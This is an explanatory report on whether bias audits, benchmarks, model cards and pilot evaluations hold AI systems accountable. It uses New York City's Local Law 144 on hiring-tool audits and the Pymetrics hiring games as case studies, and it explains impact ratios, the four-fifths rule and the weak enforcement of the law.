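# Whether bias audits, model cards and pilot evaluations make AI systems accountable

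## What the documents are and what accountability requires

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly publish four kinds of document about how those systems perform: bias audits, benchmarks, model cards and pilot evaluations. Vendors cite them when selling a system, public bodies cite them when buying or defending one, and some legislators now require them. Each offers some evidence that a person has examined the system, but what that person examined varies a good deal, and none of the documents by itself obliges anyone to change a system that performs badly.

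### Four kinds of document

A bias audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men who apply for the same job. The auditor is someone other than the system's developer or user, or is at least presented that way, and may be a consultancy that the vendor pays or a university team. Auditors usually start once the system exists. They use records of people it has already assessed or, if those aren't available, test data assembled for the audit. Regulators and customers read the results, and in principle the people the system assesses do too.

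A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Universities and independent laboratories write many of the benchmarks, and developers report their models' scores at release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces how scores reach buyers, investors, regulators and the press, as well as developers, who adjust their training in response. It also notes the familiar problem that a score becomes a worse guide to ability once developers optimise for it.

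A pilot evaluation assesses a system during a limited trial in real use, before a decision on wider use. The deployer usually writes or commissions it. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system on people, as distinct from the developer or vendor that made it. The data are the cases that staff handled during the trial, so the evaluator can see how the system works with real people and paperwork, which a benchmark cannot show. The evaluation may have few readers, often only the managers or councillors who must decide whether to continue.

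A model card is a short document in which a developer explains what a model is for, how they built and tested it, and what its known limits are. When they release a model, frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) publish a longer report called a system card, which covers capability and safety tests.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, proposed the model card to clarify the intended uses of models and reduce their use in unsuitable settings. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition and in software that flags abusive comments, but only after the systems were released and the people they failed had reported problems. Before that, buyers had little information with which to judge the systems. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has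 nine headings, including the model's version, intended use, test data and caveats.

The central part of the card reports results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter because an analyst who looks at one characteristic at a time can miss a gap. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job.

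"Model Cards for Model Reporting" contains two sample cards. One describes a detector of smiling faces, which the team tested on photographs of celebrities. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card lists detecting emotions as an unsuitable use, and race and skin type as factors the test did not cover. The other card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the terms more evenly. The team concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

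Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely that a standard strict enough to prevent misleading cards would emerge soon. They called model cards "one transparency tool among many", alongside third-party audits and better channels for user feedback. Later evidence supports their caution. Liang and colleagues analysed a large number of cards in 2024 and, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on software that drafts such cards, often found the evaluation and limitations sections incomplete or missing.

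### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For hiring tools, the standard figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends or advances, and the impact ratio compares that with the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

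That 0.8 just meets the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against a group. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, adopted with other federal agencies in 1978. If 39 women in the example had got through instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

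Many computer scientists, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) observe, use the four-fifths rule to measure whether a tool complies with the law, but the EEOC guidelines (1978) are less rigid. Agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. Two examples show why these exceptions exist. If a tool advances 39 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.78, but a gap at least that large in men's favor would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the tool treated both groups alike. If a tool advances 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

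The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out. Its guidance on algorithmic hiring tools (EEOC, 2023) carried a notice that it lacked the force of law. A low ratio does not settle a lawsuit either. The claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can then point to an equally effective alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

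The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to intent and so push employers to decide by race. The guidelines were still in effect then, and claims about unequal outcomes rest on a statute, which the opinion interprets narrowly but does not abolish. The EEOC's agenda projected a final repeal of its interpretive rules in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not issued the final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. If the guidelines are repealed, auditors could still compute the ratio, but the agency's stated willingness to treat a low ratio as evidence would disappear.

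The ratio also measures only who gets through, not whether the tool chose well. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. For systems that recognise or classify people, auditors compare error rates instead, and they have to decide which type of error to prioritise. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators may care most about people the system misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false matches.

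### Accountability as a relation

An impact ratio on a company's website is information, but accountability requires more. The clearest account of what it requires comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

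A forum can be a court, a parliament, an inspectorate, a professional tribunal or, more doubtfully, the public. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. It is enough that a consequence could follow, and in Bovens's view that possibility separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency also falls short of accountability, because an organisation can publish everything and still have no particular body that examines it.

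Suppose an employer posts an audit on its careers page showing that its CV-screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. A rejected applicant writes to ask why. The employer does not have to answer, and does not. It has given an account, but nobody is in a position to judge it. Now suppose a labour inspectorate receives the same audit, can demand an explanation, and can order the employer to stop using the tool if the explanation is poor. The employer then has a reason to examine the ratio closely before the inspectorate does, and perhaps before it buys the tool. Bovens expects that actors who foresee a bad judgement will tend to adjust their conduct in advance.

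AI systems make it harder to identify the actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, when so many people contribute to a result that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. A developer may write a careful model card for a product, but a vendor then adapts the product and a deployer uses it on people the developer never had in mind. Each of the three can truthfully refer questions about the product to another.

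*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, a good quality of an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call the organisation to account. A firm that volunteers a frank model card may well have the virtue, but the mechanism depends on what other people can do to the firm.

### Trust and trustworthiness

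Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system. The system and the people who run it are trustworthy if they reliably do what that person needs of them. A document can raise trust without any change in the system, and this happens easily in AI because most readers cannot check. Dave and colleagues liken model capabilities to what economists call a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge, so they have to rely on benchmark scores instead. Press coverage can widen the gap between trust and trustworthiness. New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools sets no ratio that a tool must reach, as Gerchick and colleagues note, but when it took effect in 2023, some news outlets said it made companies prove their software was free of bias.

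A developer who tests thoroughly and lists every failure may also lose customers to one who tests little and has little to report. An increase in trust after publication is therefore poor evidence that a document has helped its readers, because they are better off only if they trust sound systems more and unsound ones less.

### Three weaknesses

Three weaknesses recur in documents of this kind. One is that the document is only advisory, meaning nobody has to act on it. The employer's audit in the example above was advisory until the inspectorate intervened.

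A document is one-off if nobody repeats the work when the system changes. A reader who had only the card for version 1 of the toxicity classifier would be badly informed about version 5. Benchmarks have a similar problem. According to Dave and colleagues, benchmark designers still treat them as "one-shot instruments" and pay little attention to what happens once developers and buyers respond to them.

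A document is disconnected from deployment if it describes a different version, population or use from the real one. An employer who ran the smile detector on video interviews to gauge enthusiasm would have a good model card, but one that covers celebrity photographs and rules out this use.

One-off documents tend to become disconnected from the system as it changes. Repeating an audit each year does not fix every disconnection. If the test data do not resemble the employer's applicants, each new figure will still describe the wrong people.

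### Audit washing and the case for documents

Critics of algorithm audits fear that organisations will exploit these weaknesses. "Audit washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, means using an audit to give a system an unearned appearance of scrutiny. Gerchick and colleagues list it among several worries in the research literature, including that auditors may come to serve the companies that pay them, and that they may engage in "discrimination-hacking" by selecting the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures.

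A bias audit can mislead even when every number in it is correct. A tool might screen applicants for two jobs. For the first, it advances 40 of 50 men and 60 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. For the second, it advances 20 of 100 men and 7 of 50 women, a ratio of 0.7. Both ratios fall below four-fifths. An auditor who pools the jobs finds that the tool advanced 60 of 150 men and 67 of 150 women. Women now have the higher rate, men have a ratio of about 0.9, and the tool passes. This happens because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get.

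The case for documents is that a forum cannot judge what it cannot see. Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability but counts it among the "very important prerequisites". Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model might use the information in its model card to seek a remedy. Under the 1978 guidelines, if an employer has kept no data on adverse impact and has few workers from some group, the agencies may even infer adverse impact from the missing data.

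Publishing a report may also have some effect even when few readers act on it. Bovens cites the school inspectorates of the Netherlands and Britain, which put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This evidence is modest, and it concerns reports by official inspectors, which head teachers can neither write nor withhold. A vendor who chooses both the auditor and the data has more control over the audit and so faces less pressure.

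Critics and defenders agree that a document is an input to somebody's judgement, but they disagree about how often that judgement takes place. This is a factual disagreement, which can be checked case by case with six questions. The questions follow the steps from making a document to its effect, and a "no" to any of the first five usually means the document has no effect.

1. Did anyone produce the document? A duty to publish is no guarantee, especially if organisations decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them.
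2. Does it describe the system in use, in the version, on the population and for the purpose that matter?
3. Does anyone with power over the system read it? A regulator, court, council or large purchaser would qualify; a rejected applicant usually would not.
4. Must they respond? A council that can note a report and pass to the next item has no such duty.
5. Can a consequence follow, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop?
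6. Does someone repeat the work when the system changes?

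## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies in New York City from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted it in December 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly enforces consumer protection law. After two drafts and two public hearings, the department adopted a final rule in April 2023 and began enforcement that July.

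### Which tools count

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people. It excludes everyday software such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and most of the difficulty in applying the law comes from that phrase.

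DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowly defines which hiring tools the law covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement. The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific job, so the law doesn't cover software that searches for people to invite to apply.

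Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives a CV-scoring tool 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and references 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that gives the score and the interview 35% each, and references 30%, does not need one because the score does not outweigh every other criterion, although it still accounts for more than a third of each applicant's result.

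Each employer makes this assessment for itself. It does not have to register the tool or explain to anyone why the tool is exempt, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law offers no formal way to challenge the decision. Applicants cannot check the decision because they cannot see how the employer weighs its criteria. Gerchick and colleagues summarise an analysis of the public comments in which Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition partly to industry lobbying. The same analysis links lobbying to the law's limited coverage, which requires auditors to examine sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy.

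### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer using a covered tool needs a new audit every year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The vendor can still choose the auditor and supply the data. In January 2023 a member of the public, commenting on the draft rule on the city's page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warned that auditors might favour large clients unless they were subject to rules themselves. California passed laws on auditors in 2026.

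If the tool advances some applicants and rejects others, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and their fourteen combinations. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools only give scores, and the employer decides later which scores are good enough. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, works out what share of each group scored above it, and calculates the impact ratio from those shares. This ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of the groups' actual selection rates. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.

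The auditor should use records from when the tool was actually used. These may come from several employers, but an employer can rely on the audit only if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the summary must explain where the data came from.

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit summary, or a link to it, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the audit date, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must stay up for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

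Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A general statement on the employer's website is enough. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, objected to the ten-day wait and asked the city to consider exempting health care. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one, so most applicants who dislike the tool can only apply elsewhere.

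### Penalties, and the absence of a required ratio

The New York City Administrative Code sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully is a separate violation. The schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets the penalties at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. If the city applied this schedule to each day, an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe about $44,000. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. The law also gives applicants no right to sue.

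These penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. Employers are not penalized for a bad result, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's rule gives the example of an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of the Asian women do, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published these results would comply with the law. The example includes only 12 Asian women, but the same would be true of a sample of thousands.

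DCWP told auditors at a 2023 briefing that it would refer claims of discrimination by a tool to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which applies a separate law. An employer that publishes a low ratio therefore risks little from DCWP, but gives potential evidence to everyone else. Wright and colleagues argue that this creates a strong incentive not to publish the ratio, or not to learn it, since a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines.

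*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes how two states have since connected testing and liability differently. Illinois made it a civil rights violation, from January 2026, to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut borrowed from New York City's law but replaced the compulsory audit with detailed notices. When Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027, courts hearing discrimination claims may consider whether the employer tested for bias, so a judge might have to decide how much weight to give the test results.

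### Few audits, and no way to count violations

Wright and colleagues ran the first large search for the audits, about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, about 3%.

The students found no audit for some 370 employers, but the researchers decline to conclude that these employers were breaking the law, because an outsider cannot tell why an audit is missing. Some employers might not use a covered tool. Others might use one but not know about the law, have decided that their tool is exempt, or be waiting for an auditor. Some might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or sent their notices by email, which is legal. Others might have had an audit done, disliked the result and kept it private.

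Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", a term that describes what the public can know and does not accuse any employer. Researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who violate the law, because they don't know which employers it covers. Applicants don't know either. One who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no tool covered by the law or has one and has said nothing about it. This makes it harder for applicants to put pressure on employers by avoiding biased tools, as the law's drafters expected them to do.

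The published results looked good. Gerchick and colleagues report that the earlier study collected 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct reports, and that 96% were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may be because employers have discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. If employers with poor ratios are more likely to decide that they are exempt, the published audits will make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

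### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits until November 2024. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has no central collection of them, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours on careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law may not cover much of that software.

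In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit of a selection tool contains 23 ratios. If 4% of ratios were low at random, more than half of such audits would contain at least one. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

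The quality of the audits varied widely. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule requires audits to give the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% omitted it, and the researchers could not identify the job in 62%.

About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some used applicants' scores invented with a random number generator, which usually produce ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

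Audits that used real records also had problems, because auditors could combine records from many employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of interview software, and the researchers think it likely that these included results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but people applying to JetBlue want to know how the tool treats JetBlue applicants, and they usually cannot tell how much of a pooled audit's data came from there. Pooling can also hide disparities, as in the earlier example of the two jobs.

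Repeating the audits every year was supposed to keep them current. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the tool.

Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as showing no problems. One audit based entirely on test data had a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

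### How much missing data can change a ratio

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several audits these people far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far these people could move a ratio. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

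*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

A group's selection rate would be lowest if the tool rejected every applicant whose demographic group is unknown, and highest if it selected all of them. Dividing these two rates by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group had a selection rate of 0.5. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, which is above four-fifths. Now suppose that another 50 applicants, whose group wasn't recorded, all belong to this group. If the tool rejected all 50, the group's selection rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50, the rate is 95 ÷ 150, or about 0.63, and the ratio is about 1.27. (The ratio can exceed 1 because the calculation holds the comparison rate fixed at 0.5.)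 The reported 0.9 is therefore consistent with either a serious disadvantage or an advantage for the group.

When the researchers did this for every audit that disclosed the necessary numbers, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the unknown applicants will hardly ever all belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a fifth of known applicants, it would receive 10 of the 50 unknown applicants, and its ratio would lie between about 0.82 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell to 28%.

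The milder figure is more realistic, though people who withhold their race may differ from those who give it. Even that figure leaves more than a quarter of the ratios in doubt. The city could easily reduce this uncertainty by requiring auditors to report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool had selected 20 of the 50 in the example, the ratio would be between about 0.69 and 1.08, whichever of the 50 belonged to the group.

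### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could have asked employers questions that researchers could not ask. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

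DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and conducted the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results.) DCWP's staff had a workbook for such reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but made little use of either.

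The 32 companies came from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's published lists of employers with audits online. The city therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply and that others had already found. An employer that used a covered tool and published nothing could not appear in the sample.

The department relied on complaints to catch such employers, but Cunningham and Witt report that it received very few in those two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and enquiries. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

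Better call routing would help, but probably not much. To complain, applicants must know that an employer used a tool, that the law covered the tool, and that the audit was missing or defective, and employers alone hold most of that information. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could act on its own initiative and rarely did.

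In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time had already told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga noted that it had not received a significant number of complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach".

### The city's response

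DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

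However, the department declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified, though it might look at some. Its reasoning is weak, because an agency that investigates mainly in response to complaints, and whose complaint line loses most calls, would see little evidence of non-compliance no matter how common it was.

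The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In February 2026, DCWP (2026) announced inspections across the city and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies. This shows that the department can approach a whole industry without waiting for complaints, although the campaign concerned predatory practices by agencies, not bias audits.

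Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. In July 2026 the city's rules website still listed the 2023 rule, with no amendment. In August the department's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, contained only the 2023 rule and related materials, with no announcement of penalties. That same month, Cunningham and Witt still discussed what would happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

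### Withdrawal or avoidance

A law like this could work even if it produced few audits. An employer that learned its tool was biased, or feared that an audit would show it, might stop using the tool and publish no audit. That would spare applicants a bad system. Vendors might also correct their products before an audit. But researchers have no comparable set of audits from before July 2023, so they cannot tell whether the mostly high ratios reflect improvement.

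There is little evidence that employers withdrew their tools. Gerchick and colleagues could find no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of those employers may have stopped using the tool, possibly because of the law. But an employer could also have kept the tool and given its score so little weight that the rule no longer applied, or let the audit lapse. The researchers may also have missed some successors.

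Even if an employer really stopped using the tool, applicants would not necessarily benefit. The employer would probably go back to having people read CVs, and no law requires it to publish how those people treat women or Black applicants. One member of the public complained in a comment on the draft rule that a recruiter who rejects a CV after ten seconds leaves no record that anyone could audit. Applicants would be better off if the recruiter were fairer than the software, but the law produces no information about that.

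Avoidance has more support, though mostly from the design of the law. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and an exempt employer publishes nothing that a claimant could use in court. An employer that actually gave the score less weight would have changed its conduct somewhat, since other criteria would matter more, but one that only described its process differently would have changed nothing for applicants.

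The law created a market for auditors and a body of public data, and without those data neither research team could have shown how weak many of the audits are. To find out whether employers withdrew their tools or merely avoided the law, DCWP would have to ask those that publish no audit what software they use and how they weigh its scores. In its reply to the Comptroller, which predates Levine, the department ruled out a process for finding such employers.

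## Pymetrics: a hiring tool audited once, then studied in use

Researchers who studied New York's bias audits had to work from the summaries that employers posted. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software to large employers, gave two university teams much more access. In 2020 it paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine how it built its models and tested them for bias, and Pymetrics passed their audit. It later gave a second team the records of about four million applications that the models had scored. That team found dozens of jobs for which the software recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than other applicants.

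### How the tool worked

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which Pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. In one game, players popped balloons. The software recorded how each person played but did not use their CV.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for each client. The client chose employees who already did the job well, typically 50 to 100, and they played the games too. Pymetrics then trained a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players in its database. Applicants whose play resembled the employees' got high scores.

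Pymetrics' models scored applicants from 0 to 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) treats a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", on Pymetrics' advice, although some clients used finer grades. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. The employer decided whom to interview, but with about 2,400 applications per position, recruiters were unlikely to look at applicants the models had not recommended.

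Pymetrics tried to remove bias before it released a model. It did not use race or sex as inputs. Its data scientists tested each model on a separate sample, usually more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. They looked for the combination of game data that predicted well with the least difference between groups. Under the company's rules, they could release a model only if the lowest group pass rate was more than four-fifths of the highest. The company also said it retested models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

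### What the first audit examined

Wilson and colleagues set out to verify the claim about testing before release. They asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether models used race or sex directly, and whether a client could get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data. They also asked whether staff could release an untested model, and whether the company's data cleaning could make the test misleading.

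Pymetrics gave the auditors its code and the working files for seven models it had built for clients, but only one file came with the data behind it. The company had more than 600 active client projects that year.

The code did what Pymetrics said it did. The auditors fed it manipulated employee data and could not get a biased model to pass the test. The software did not prevent data scientists from skipping the test, but each had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review the work. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard and concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed.

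The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work. They could not establish that the test group resembled the people who would apply for a given job, and they pointed to the yearly retests on real applicants as a reasonable remedy if it did not. The retests were therefore the main protection against such a mismatch, but the auditors had not checked them.

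Pymetrics's payment raised a question about the auditors' independence. The money was a grant to the university, which received all of it before the auditors delivered their findings. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly, but the auditors kept the final say over what they wrote. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics. According to a note in the paper, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

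### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues studied what the models did once employers were using them. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The researchers first pooled all their data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

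The team then took each position separately. It counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a z-test, which compares the gap with the gaps that chance tends to produce:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, *s*₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the tool treated both groups alike, a z of at least 1.96 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time.

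Suppose that for job A the tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.6. The combined rate is 0.4, which makes the denominator of z about 0.069, so z is 0.2 ÷ 0.069, or 2.9, and the gap is significant. If the tool instead recommends 10 of 20 white applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.6, but z falls to 1.3. The gap is then not significant, so the position does not count.

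Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter limit for significance when striking gaps are rare. Chance would produce a gap like job A's about 0.4% of the time. If job A had the only striking gap among 100 jobs, the limit would be 5% ÷ 100, or 0.05%, and job A would not be flagged. If nine other jobs had even more striking gaps, job A's limit would be ten times higher, 0.5%, and it would be flagged. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to about 5%.

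Before the correction, 136 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants showed adverse impact on them. After it, 82 did.

| Group | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
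| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

Several summaries describe these figures imprecisely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which the researchers wrote themselves, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the 10.6% as a share of all the jobs in the data, but it covers only the jobs that could be analysed. More than half could not be, because they had too few applicants recorded as Black or too little race data overall.

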